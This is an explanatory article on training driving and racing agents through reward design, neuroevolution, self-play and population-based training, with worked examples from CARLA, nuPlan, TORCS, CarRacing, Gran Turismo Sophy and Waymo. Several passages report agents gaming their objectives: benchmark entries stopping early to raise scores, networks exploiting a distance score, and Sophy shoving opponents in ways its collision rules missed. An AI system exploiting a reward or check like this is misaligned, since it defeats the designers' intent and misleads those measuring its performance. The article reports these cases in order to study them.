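# Training AI drivers by evolution, competition and reward

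## What do reward, fitness and competition mean when a car is trained?

A self-driving car runs software that converts readings from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar into steering and acceleration. Engineers usually divide the job into perception, which finds nearby vehicles, people, lanes and signals; prediction, which estimates where other road users will go; and planning, which chooses the car's path. Programmers can write the planner as a set of rules or train it, often to copy human drivers. They can also train it by breeding many variants of a network and keeping the best, by having simulated drivers compete for the same road, or by giving each moment of driving a numerical score and adjusting the network to raise the total.

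*CARLA* (2017), which introduced the widely used driving simulator of the same name, compared three approaches to driving. The first was a pipeline of a vision module, a rule-based planner and a controller. The other two were neural networks that map sensor input directly to driving commands, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning.

A driving policy is the function that maps what the car observes to steering and acceleration, or to a planned path that a controller then follows. The policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), trained in Apple's Gigaflow simulator, has twelve possible actions, each a combination of forward and sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An episode is one simulated drive, from the opening scene to a crash, an arrival or a time limit. In *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues,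 2023), the simulator loads a scene, then the policy repeatedly observes and acts while the simulator computes the next state, until the episode ends.

In a closed-loop simulator, the policy's actions change what happens next. The documentation of nuPlan (2023), a planning benchmark from the driverless-car company Motional, describes a contest with both open-loop and closed-loop challenges. In the open-loop challenge, the software compares the plan with the path the human driver took over the next three, five and eight seconds, but the plan never moves the car. In the closed-loop challenges, the plan moves a simulated car, so braking late at second four leaves less room at second five.

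Simulators also differ in the input they give the policy. CARLA can render camera images, which lets researchers train perception and planning together, but *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of such pixel-level simulators at tens of frames per second. The paper's own simulator, built at the company Applied Intuition, gives the policy a list of positions, speeds and road edges, and reaches 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor. Most large reinforcement learning studies of driving use this kind of input, so they test planning with most of the perception problem removed.

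### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to output what the driver did in each recorded situation. When the network drives for itself, its errors can take the car into situations that the recordings never covered, a problem researchers call covariate shift. For example, if the network steers slightly too far left and ends up 30 centimetres off the human's line, few recordings start from there, so its next output is a little worse and the car drifts further away.

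A rough calculation shows how fast the error grows. If a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and, in the worst case, never returns to the path, it will spend an average of about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ out of $T$ steps off the path. A policy that recovered at once would spend only $\varepsilon T$. For one mistake per thousand steps and a drive of 150 steps (15 seconds at ten steps a second), that is about 11 steps off the path against 0.15. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the worst-case number. Real policies fall somewhere in between because they correct some errors, and developers can teach recovery by adding altered copies of the recorded drives to the training data, as is done for nuPlan's own example planner.

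Behaviour cloning has two other weaknesses. Fu and colleagues mention causal confusion, in which the network learns to respond to something that correlates with the right action instead of to its cause. For example, it might learn to brake whenever the car is already braking. Wu and colleagues point out that dense merges, aggressive cut-ins and near misses with pedestrians are rare in driving logs, so a policy trained on logs gets little practice in the situations that matter most for safety.

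### Reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded driver with a reward function, a rule that gives a number $r_t$ to each step of driving. In Gigaflow the rule adds points for reaching waypoints and subtracts them for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at red and uncomfortable acceleration, among other things. The policy learns to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

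$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 steps a second, a reward 10 seconds away counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward 30 seconds away counts for 5%.

Discounting can make running a red light score higher than waiting for green. Suppose the destination is just past a red light, and a driver gains 10 points for arriving but loses 5 for running the light. Going at once scores 5, while waiting ten seconds scores only 3.7 after discounting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping every red light in training to ten seconds or less.

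The value function $V(s)$ is the return a policy can expect from situation $s$ if it carries on driving as it does now. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. The advantage of an action compares that action with the policy's average behaviour in the same situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the policy as before. On a straight empty road most sensible actions have an advantage close to zero. Braking for a pedestrian who has stepped out has a large positive one, even though the return may be poor whatever the car does, and this is why learning algorithms prefer advantages to raw returns: they separate a good action from a lucky situation.

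Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which both Gigaflow and TerraZero use, turns advantages into changes of the network. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, choosing its actions with some randomness, and the critic's estimates supply an advantage for each action. The update then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. But driving done by the old policy is poor evidence about how a very different policy would fare, so PPO limits the step. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

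$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ (here the width of the permitted band, often 0.2) has nothing to do with the error rate above. If braking had a probability of 0.10 in some situation and worked out well, the formula gives no credit for raising it beyond 0.12. The updated policy then drives a fresh batch.

### Fitness

Evolutionary methods use no critic or advantages. They start with a population of candidates, say 100 networks with random weights, and let each one drive. Fitness is the single score each candidate gets for its whole performance. Selection keeps only the highest scorers. Mutation refills the population with copies of the survivors that have small random changes to their weights, and some methods also mix the weights of two parents. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations. Searching for a network's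 weights or structure this way is called neuroevolution. Population-based training, which Waymo applied to perception in 2019, combines selection of the training settings with ordinary gradient learning of the weights.

Suppose a car turns left, clips a kerb nine seconds into a 15-second drive and then reaches its goal. The designer gives 0.1 points for each of the 150 steps of forward movement, takes away 5 for the kerb and adds 10 for the goal. A reinforcement learner receives a reward at each of the 150 steps. The loss of 5 arrives at step 90, so the critic can learn to lower its estimate for the moments just before, when the car was turning too tightly, and the update makes that steering less likely. An evolutionary method receives only the total, 20, after the drive is over. A sibling that waited longer before turning, missed the kerb and scored 25 would survive. The procedure doesn't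 identify which of the 150 steering commands caused the 5-point loss, so the designer has to rely on many candidates and generations to find out by elimination.

Fitness is useful when a designer wants to select on a quantity that nobody knows how to split into steps, such as whether a passenger would ride again. It also needs no discount factor, so a long wait at a red light lowers the score only by as much as the designer chooses. But each lesson takes a great deal of driving, and luck can distort the scores. A mediocre candidate that met light traffic can outscore a better one unless every candidate drives enough episodes to even this out. In the example, fitness was the undiscounted sum of the rewards, so the two methods can use the same measure and still learn very differently from it.

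### Who competes with whom

"Competition" has three meanings in this field.

Candidates in an evolutionary search compete to survive, but only through the ranking of their scores, so each may drive alone on an empty track. The candidates do not have to be drivers, since selection works equally well on networks that detect pedestrians.

Road users in one simulated world compete for space. When two cars reach a narrowing lane, each would gain by going first, but both lose if neither gives way. Both drivers lose points in a crash, whereas in chess one side's loss is the other's win. Good driving therefore includes a fair amount of cooperation. In self-play, the policy under training also controls the other road users, either in its current form or as earlier copies. Wu and colleagues explain that the traffic then becomes more competent as the policy does, so the difficulty rises without anyone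 designing harder lessons.

A driver can also compete with a generator of hard scenarios, a program that scores when the driver fails. The generator might choose when a cyclist appears from behind a van, or how sharply another car cuts in. Its designer has to restrict it to situations that a competent driver could survive, because otherwise it would win simply by placing a wall two metres in front of a moving car. Random variation doesn't count as competition, because it doesn't search for the current driver's weak points. TerraZero, for example, fills its maps with construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, but draws them at random.

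One project can combine reward, fitness and competition. During the development of Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used population-based training to pick some of the settings for self-play. Whole training runs therefore competed to be kept, while the cars within each run competed for space on the road.

### How test suites score a drive

Researchers mostly compare trained drivers on three public test suites: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. Waymax is a simulator that Fu and colleagues built on recordings from Waymo's cars.

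| Suite | Length of one drive | Who controls the other cars | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Several minutes, on routes of 1–3 km in the Gigaflow tests | Rule-based traffic, plus staged events such as a pedestrian darting out | Share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction |
| nuPlan (closed loop) | Up to 15 seconds | A replay of the recording, or a car-following formula | Zero for serious faults; otherwise a weighted average of progress, safety margin, speed and comfort |
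| Waymax | About 8 seconds, after 1 second of set-up | A car-following formula on recorded paths, or any model the user supplies | Six separate measures, with no official total |

The car-following formula is the intelligent driver model (IDM). It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to whatever is in front:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

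Here $a$ is the acceleration limit, $v_0$ is the desired speed, $s^*$ is the safe gap, and $\delta$ is usually 4. On an open road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up towards $v_0$. The same term makes the car brake as it closes the gap to the car ahead. The formula doesn't include steering, so an IDM car cannot swerve around an obstacle or negotiate a merge the way a person would.

In CARLA the driving score is the percentage of the route completed times an infraction penalty. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each offence multiplied the score by a fixed factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept those factors. In March 2025 the organisers stopped multiplying the score by a factor for each offence because, according to CARLA's announcement, entrants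 had found that they scored higher by stopping partway. Under the old rule, a car that ran one red light in every tenth of the route would score 2.8 points if it finished, but 10.3 if it stopped after three tenths.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead divides the percentage of the route completed by one plus a sum of coefficients, 0.70 for each vehicle collision and 0.40 for each red light run. The same careless car now gets 20 points for finishing and 13.6 for stopping early. Scores for a single offence have changed little. A car that completes its route scores 71 after running one red light and 59 after hitting one vehicle.

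nuPlan scores those two offences very differently. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian sets the score for that drive to zero. So does leaving the drivable area, driving more than six metres against oncoming traffic, or covering less than a fifth of the distance that the human driver covered. Any other drive gets a weighted average in which progress and time to collision have weight 5 each, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2. The score has no term for running a red light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues observe that running one can even raise the score, since hard braking loses comfort points and progress earns them.

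A car that brakes harder than 4.05 m/s² loses the whole comfort term, which is 2 parts in 16, or an eighth of the score, while a car that runs the red light loses nothing if it keeps clear of crossing traffic. Running the light adds little to the progress score where the recorded driver stopped for it, because nuPlan caps progress at what that driver achieved. nuPlan's light states are estimates inferred from how the traffic moved, so a penalty based on them would sometimes punish a car for obeying the real signal. This may be why nuPlan has no penalty for running a red light.

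Waymax's six published measures do not cover red lights either. Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles' outlines as a collision, whoever caused it, whereas nuPlan does not penalise a car that another vehicle hits from behind. Waymax has no official formula for combining its measures into a single score, so the Gigaflow team devised one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reuses that formula and notes that it is unofficial. The recorded human drives score at most 99.07% on it, slightly less than Gigaflow's 99.16%.

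## How were drivers evolved in racing games, and what replaced them?

Racing games suited the first evolved drivers because a simulated car can crash thousands of times without harm, and distance or lap time can serve as the fitness score. Much of the early work used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator that also hosted competitions. According to *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues, 2013), the usual task gave drivers a small set of ready-made features, such as the distance to the edge of the track, so they did not have to process images. A few dozen inputs need only a small network, which evolution can train well.

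### The genetic algorithm loop

Sainath, Vignesh and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Neuroevolution in Autonomous Cars*, built a simple version in the Unreal Engine 4 game engine. Each car's network receives the distances to surrounding obstacles, the car's speed and the angle at which it is sliding. Its outputs set the throttle, brake and steering. Each generation of about 50 cars goes through four steps:

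1. Let the cars drive, remove those that crash or make too little progress, and record how far each one got along the course.
2. Select the top tenth, which is five networks.
3. Cross the survivors by averaging about 80% of their weights, connection by connection, with more influence for the higher scorers.
4. Mutate about 20% of the weights by replacing them with random values.

If two survivors drove 300 and 100 metres and their weights on the same connection are 0.8 and 0.4, the distance-weighted average is 0.7, which is closer to the better driver's value.

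Sainath and colleagues added a rule that distance counts towards the score only while the car is travelling within 10 degrees of the direction it points, because otherwise networks could game the score. With this rule, front-wheel-drive cars needed 12 to 38 generations to complete the course without crashing. Rear-wheel-drive cars, which slide more easily, needed 97 to 225. The mutation and crossover rates that produced results fastest differed between the two kinds of car, but they give only one result per setting, so this may be luck.

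Averaging the weights of two networks that drive well can produce one that drives badly. Suppose that in one network the first hidden neuron handles left turns and the second handles right turns, while in the other the roles are swapped. Each of these neurons in the averaged network does half of each job, and the network may not be able to turn at all.

### NEAT: evolving the structure too

NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT) deals with this flaw and also spares the designer from choosing the network's size. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Neural Network Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) applied it to pole balancing, a standard test in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Racing researchers later took up the method.

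NEAT starts with very small networks, and mutations can add a neuron or a connection as well as change a weight. Every new piece of structure gets an innovation number, a label that its descendants inherit. When NEAT crosses two networks, it lines up connections with the same number, so it can combine parts that share an origin even if the networks have different structures.

A new neuron usually makes a car drive worse at first because evolution has not yet tuned its weights. If the changed network had to compete with the whole population, selection would remove it within a generation or two. NEAT therefore sorts networks into species by how similar their structures are, and each network competes mainly within its own species. In Ishtiaq, Anees and colleagues' *Comparative Study of Q-Learning and NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2022), the algorithm dropped a species if it did not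 improve within 10 generations.

### CMA-ES and evolution strategies

Evolution strategies keep one set of weights as a centre, sample a cloud of candidates around it, and move the centre towards the candidates that scored well. They can do this without crossing individual parents. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns the shape of the cloud. If the best recent candidates braked earlier and steered harder, CMA-ES stretches the cloud in that combined direction, so more of the next candidates will do both.

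CMA-ES stores this shape as one number for each weight and one for each pair of weights. That is 376,278 numbers for a network with 867 weights and about 500 billion for one with a million, so researchers mostly use the method on networks of up to a few thousand weights.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler strategy that can handle larger networks. Their cloud is round and has a fixed width $\sigma$. They let $n$ candidates drive, each with the current weights plus $\sigma$ times a random vector $\varepsilon_i$, and record each candidate's score $F_i$. The direction of the update is then

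$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

and the new weights are the old ones plus a small multiple of $g$.

Take a network with a single weight of 0.50, and let $\sigma = 0.1$. Two mirrored perturbations, $\varepsilon = +1$ and $\varepsilon = -1$, give candidates with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. If they score 12 and 8, then

$$g = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.1}\,(12 \times 1 + 8 \times (-1)) = \frac{4}{0.2} = 20$$

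The score rises by about 20 points per unit of weight, so the weight should go up. With a learning rate of 0.001, it moves to 0.52. Mirroring cancels out anything that raises both scores equally. If an easier track had added 100 points to each, $g$ would still be 20. Salimans and colleagues also replaced the raw scores with ranks, so that one exceptionally good drive could not dominate an update.

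### From TORCS to CarRacing

*Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (O'Connor, Lorentzen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the TORCS work. One project used NEAT to evolve controllers for aggressive overtaking and for safe driving that beat the hand-coded competition bots. Another tuned a driving controller with CMA-ES and reached competitive lap times. These competitions tested drivers against other people's programs, so we can infer little from the results about how an evolved driver would fare against a good human player.

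Driving from camera images was much harder for evolution because images need large networks. Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues considered it infeasible to evolve tens of thousands of weights one by one, so in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) they compressed the weights. They described each table of weights with a small set of coefficients for wave-like patterns, much as a JPEG file describes a photograph, and evolution searched over the coefficients. If 200 coefficients described a million weights, the search would have 200 dimensions instead of a million. However, this method can only find networks with fairly smooth patterns of weights.

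With this encoding, the team evolved networks of more than a million weights that drove a TORCS car using images from the driver's viewpoint.

Another way to keep the search small is to train the driver's vision with gradients instead of evolving it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, using CarRacing, a game seen from above with a new random track for every drive. The driver loses 0.1 points per frame and earns points for each tile of track it covers, up to 1,000 for a complete track. The task counts as solved when a driver averages 900 points over 100 consecutive tracks, which allows very few mistakes.

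Ha and Schmidhuber's driver has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and a memory network predicts the next list from what has happened so far. They trained both networks by gradient descent on 10,000 drives with random actions, without the reward. The third part, the controller, turns the outputs of the other two into steering, acceleration and braking. It is a linear formula with 867 weights (for each of the three actions, one weight per input for 288 inputs, plus a constant), and CMA-ES evolved only this part.

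In *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, each generation of the search had 64 candidates, and each candidate drove 16 tracks to reduce the effect of luck. After 1,800 generations, the best controller averaged a score of 900.46 over 1,024 tracks. Tuning its 867 parameters took about 1.8 million drives.

| Driver | Average score over 100 tracks |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN), reinforcement learning | 343 ± 18 |
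| A3C, reinforcement learning, two versions | 591 ± 45 and 652 ± 10 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | 838 ± 11 |
| Evolved controller with vision only | 632 ± 251 |
| Evolved controller with vision and a hidden layer | 788 ± 141 |
| Evolved controller with vision and memory | 906 ± 21 |

This was the first reported solution of the task, as far as Ha and Schmidhuber knew, but it is weak evidence that evolution learns better than reinforcement learning. With vision alone, the evolved controller did about as well as A3C, and most of the later gain came from a memory network trained by gradient descent. The reinforcement learning scores also came from other people's earlier work, so nobody had compared the methods with the same inputs or the same amount of driving.

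Luck remained a problem even in this simple game. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019), which evolved a similar agent for CarRacing, retested leading candidates 20 times and averaged the results before choosing the best.

Some researchers compared evolution directly with reinforcement learning, but on a small scale. In *GridSim*, Trăsnea, Marina and colleagues (2019) built a two-dimensional driving simulator and compared a genetic algorithm with a DQN in five scenarios, including highways and inner-city streets. They report that the evolved driver converged faster and had a smaller speed error in all five. But the genetic algorithm's fitness consisted of distance and speed, while 70% of the DQN's reward depended on its lowest sensor reading and only 15% on speed, so the DQN would naturally do worse on a test of speed. The paper also reports no repeated runs.

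Ishtiaq and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem, because they plot the Q-learning car's reward and the NEAT car's fitness (distance times speed) on unrelated scales. Sainath and colleagues conclude that evolution makes early learning several times faster, but they never trained a car by another method. These studies show that evolution can produce a network that gets round a simple track, but not which method is better.

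Researchers still evolve racing controllers directly, though the problems remain small. A 2025 experiment by O'Connor and colleagues used NEAT to evolve controllers that steer a spacecraft with inertia around a walled two-dimensional circuit. Each controller receives 23 numbers as input, and touching a wall ends the attempt. Each of the five trials ran for 1,000 generations of 200 candidates, and every candidate attempted one lap from each of two starting points, for a total of 400,000 attempts per trial. The first complete laps came between generations 132 and 426. Average lap times eventually fell from 58.3 to 42.5 seconds from one starting point, and from 59.1 to 45.9 seconds from the other. The best controllers entered corners wide, cut to the inside and ran wide again, as human racers do. These improvements are measured against each trial's first complete lap, and the experiment did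 not compare NEAT with reinforcement learning.

### Why gradients took over

A single score per drive carries little information about which action mattered, as the example of the clipped kerb showed. The size of the network makes this worse. Suppose that close to the current weights the score changes along a straight slope $s$, and that luck plays no part. If an evolution strategy tests $m$ mirrored pairs on a network with $d$ weights, the expected squared error of its estimate $g$, relative to the squared length of the true slope, is

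$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2} = \frac{d+1}{m}$$

The error arises because every candidate changes all the weights at once, so the estimate for each weight includes the effects of changing the others. For the CarRacing controller, which has 867 weights, it takes 868 pairs of drives to reduce the error to the size of the slope itself. A network with a million weights would need about two million drives for one update of the same quality.

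Reinforcement learning avoids most of this search. Backpropagation, the standard way of finding gradients in a neural network, computes how each weight affected the probability of each action. The learner only has to estimate whether the action was good, and a reward at every step helps it do so. Some algorithms also store past driving and learn from it many times, whereas a basic evolution strategy uses each drive only once.

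Salimans and colleagues object that the number of weights overstates the difficulty. Feeding every input into a linear model twice doubles the number of weights but doesn't make the problem harder. Noisy updates can also add up to progress over many rounds. Their evolution strategy matched the final performance of A3C on most of the Atari games they tried, although it needed 3 to 10 times as much data.

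They also point to several advantages of evolution. It works equally well whether the score arrives at every step or only at the end. It can also train a controller with hard switches, which block gradients. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable reward either, but the usual methods need a differentiable network. In basic policy-gradient methods, the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of steps in an episode, which doesn't happen with an evolution strategy. Reinforcement learners reduce this noise with discounting and a critic, but both can bias what the policy learns, as the red-light example showed for discounting.

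Evolution strategies are also easy to run in parallel. If each machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations and only needs to send out its own score. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. The method also needed about a third as much computation for a given amount of data, because it uses no critic or backpropagation.

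That trade works when simulation is fast, but it works badly in a game like Gran Turismo Sport, which runs only in real time on a PlayStation. The reinforcement learner that later beat the game's best players spent about eight days on ten consoles learning to drive alone on the track. If evolution needed 3 to 10 times as much data, the same training would take 24 to 80 days, or proportionally more consoles. This is a rough estimate, since nobody seems to have compared the two methods on this game. In larger driving projects, evolutionary selection is now mostly used for other jobs, such as choosing training settings or traffic scenarios, while gradient-based methods train the driver.

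### Gran Turismo Sophy

Lap time is an awkward reward because it arrives only once per lap. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded progress along the course instead. Their AI driver, alone on the track, beat the fastest of more than 50,000 human players. Beating top players in races with other cars took about another year. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI developed to race against the world's best players.

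Sophy receives a map of the next six seconds of track, as 60 points along each edge and the centre line, together with the exact position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars. It does not receive the screen image. Ten times a second it outputs one number for throttle or brake and one for steering.

The algorithm is a variant of soft actor-critic. It pairs critics with an actor, the network that chooses the actions. The word "soft" refers to a small bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice, so that the driver continues to explore. A buffer holds about ten million recent steps of driving for the networks to learn from repeatedly. Wurman and colleagues made two changes to the critic:

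- It predicts 32 points of the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Without this change, Sophy would not have beaten the best human time on the Lago Maggiore track.
- It learns from the actual rewards of the next several steps before relying on its own estimate of what follows. The version that raced in October 2021 used seven steps.

Sophy could get round a track after a few hours of training and was faster than 95% of the human reference group within a day or two. It then took nine or more days, and over 45,000 hours of driving, to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times. In July 2021, three top players each tried to beat its times. Emily Jones was 1.5 seconds slower on the Seaside track, Igor Fraga was 1.8 seconds slower on the Circuit de la Sarthe (the Le Mans track), and Valerio Gallo was 0.2 seconds slower on Maggiore.

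The reward was a sum of eight terms, and the team tuned their weights by hand for each track.

| Term | What Sophy gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Gains the distance covered along the centre line, but nothing while off course |
| Off course | Loses in proportion to the time off course and the square of the speed (on Sarthe, the speed itself) |
| Wall contact | Loses in proportion to the contact time and the square of the speed |
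| Tyre slip | Loses when the tyres slide, except on Sarthe |
| Passing | Gains the distance made up on each nearby car, and loses any distance that car makes up |
| Any collision | Loses a fixed amount, whoever is to blame |
| Rear-end collision | Loses in proportion to the square of the speed difference |
| Unsporting collision | Loses a further fixed amount, on Sarthe only |

When progress was the only reward, Sophy learned to stay behind a fast opponent, because following safely earned plenty of points and overtaking risked a crash. The passing term made overtaking worthwhile by rewarding Sophy for gaining ground on an opponent. It deducted the same amount for losing that ground, so Sophy couldn't earn points by repeatedly dropping back and passing again.

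### Choosing the opponents

Self-play prepared Sophy poorly for racing against people. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would before a difficult corner. A driver trained only against copies of itself hasn't learned to allow for this, so it runs into the car ahead and gets the penalty.

Wurman and colleagues therefore trained Sophy against a mix of its earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. They tested this choice by training other versions against different opponents. Versions trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive and caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned that being close to another car usually ends in a crash, so they kept away and became less competitive.

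Some skills also require an opponent to be in the right place. In a slipstream pass, the driver follows another car closely on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The chance may come up a few times in a race or not at all. If the car ahead always keeps to the right, Sophy learns to pass only on the left. On the advice of a retired competitive player, the team set up such situations deliberately, using simple controllers to steer the opponents along chosen lines. They also fixed the share of each situation in every training batch, because Sophy otherwise lost skills it had already learned.

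The last stage of Sophy's development used something like evolutionary selection, but without mutation or breeding. Sophy's abilities kept fluctuating after its overall performance had levelled off, with one saved version slightly better at slipstreaming and the next better at a chicane (a tight series of bends). The team filtered the saved versions by lap times and collisions, tested them on set tasks and raced the finalists against each other. A committee and human test drivers made the final choice.

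### The two races of 2021

Four Sophy cars raced against four of the world's best players, who were all from Japan because of pandemic travel restrictions. In each of three races, drivers scored from 10 points for first place down to 1 for last, with double points on Sarthe. The humans won 86 to 70 on 2 July. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won 104 to 52 and took the first two places in all three races.

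Between the events, the team enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and adjusted some inputs and rewards. The races can't show which change mattered most, and the sample is small, with six races against the same four people.

On Sarthe in October, one Sophy car started from the front, collided with a human driver in the first chicane and dropped to last place, but still won. Sophy's strategy was less impressive than its driving. It tended to pass at the first opportunity, even when the opponent had enough straight road left to pass it back. It also fought hard to overtake drivers who would soon have to slow down for a penalty. The inputs that Wurman and colleagues list don't include opponents' penalties, which may explain this.

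Sophy and the human drivers each had advantages. Sophy had exact measurements and could see behind itself as clearly as ahead, while the humans could change gear manually and adjust their controls more often. Sophy reacted in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for professional athletes. When the team retrained Sophy with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, it still beat the best human lap time on Maggiore, but they tested this only with Sophy alone on the track.

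### Why sporting conduct was hard to penalise

Racing rules allow some contact between cars, and human stewards decide whether a driver deserves a penalty by considering who caused the contact and how it affected the other car's race. The game only gave Sophy a signal that contact had occurred. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the developers tried to make up for the missing information.

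The developers began by penalizing Sophy for every collision. Because it lost points even when another car hit it, Sophy became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. A version trained with very large penalties pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. They had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, drawing on conversations with stewards. Sophy learned to hit opponents in ways that each version of the rules did not cover. Just over a week before the July event, it was pushing cars out of the way in a test against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The drivers warned that it would be thrown out of a real race.

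The solution combined the two approaches. A small penalty for any contact covered collisions that the other rules missed. Larger penalties discouraged the worst behaviour, which was hitting a car from behind and, on Sarthe, other clearly unsporting contact. According to Sony AI, Sophy didn't become timid again because it had by then learned to drive close to other cars more safely and was training against better opponents. The same penalty can therefore make a driver timid or competitive, depending on its skill and its training opponents.

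Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties in Sophy's reward by removing some or all of them. Sophy became much more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged it far too unsportsmanlike. The final version still incurred penalties in races. In July, Sophy's team received two collision penalties and a warning, while the humans received one penalty. On Sarthe in October, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

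### After Sophy

In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, one referee found the work thorough and sound but doubted that it was general or novel enough for the journal. The doubt about generality is partly justified, because the team adjusted the reward for each track, chose the practice situations with an expert and selected the final drivers by hand. Sophy also relied on a map and the exact position of every nearby car.

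Later projects removed some of that special information. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a driver that uses images and races alone. To count as superhuman, it had to beat the fastest player in each scenario, from a set of more than 130,000 recorded laps. The researchers retrained Sophy for the newer Gran Turismo 7 and treated its results as an upper bound, because Sophy still had the map.

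*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) extends image-based driving to races against other cars. According to the paper, a simulator can easily supply the track layout and opponents' positions, but a real car has great difficulty obtaining them.

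## How did Waymo use evolutionary selection to train perception?

Most of the evolved racing drivers had small networks, because evolution had to find every weight by trial and error. Population-based training (PBT) removes that limit on size by using gradient descent to find the weights and evolving only the training settings. In 2019 the driverless-car company Waymo and the AI laboratory DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, reported using PBT on a network that detects pedestrians and cyclists.

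### How population-based training works

Researchers call these settings hyperparameters. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. If it is too high, performance swings wildly, and if it is too low, training takes too long. The best value tends to change during training. Engineers used to either start many runs with random settings and keep the best, which wasted most of the computing on poor settings, or tune by hand over one run after another, which took weeks.

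Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two at DeepMind. One version of their method works like this:

1. Start a population of networks, each with random weights and random hyperparameters.
2. Train each network separately by gradient descent for a set number of steps.
3. Score each network on the measure that the designer cares about.
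4. Replace each network in the worst fifth with a copy of one from the best fifth, including both its weights and its hyperparameters.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are 20 networks and one of the best four has a learning rate of 0.010. A network from the bottom four copies its weights, keeping what it has learned, and continues training with a learning rate of 0.008 or 0.012. If lower rates keep doing better, five 20% cuts in a row bring the rate down to 0.0033. PBT therefore produces a schedule of settings instead of a single best value, as the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out.

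A toy problem in the 2017 paper shows why copying weights matters. The aim is to maximise

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

but the learner can only follow the gradient of a substitute,

$$\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the hyperparameters. Two learners start with both $\theta$ values at 0.9. One has $h = (1, 0)$, so it can only shrink $\theta_0$, and the other has $h = (0, 1)$, so it can only shrink $\theta_1$. Each ends with one value at zero and the other stuck at 0.9, for a score of $1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$. With PBT, the weaker learner copies the better one's position every four steps and slightly changes its own direction. The pair then reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, which lets one learner build on progress that it couldn't have made itself.

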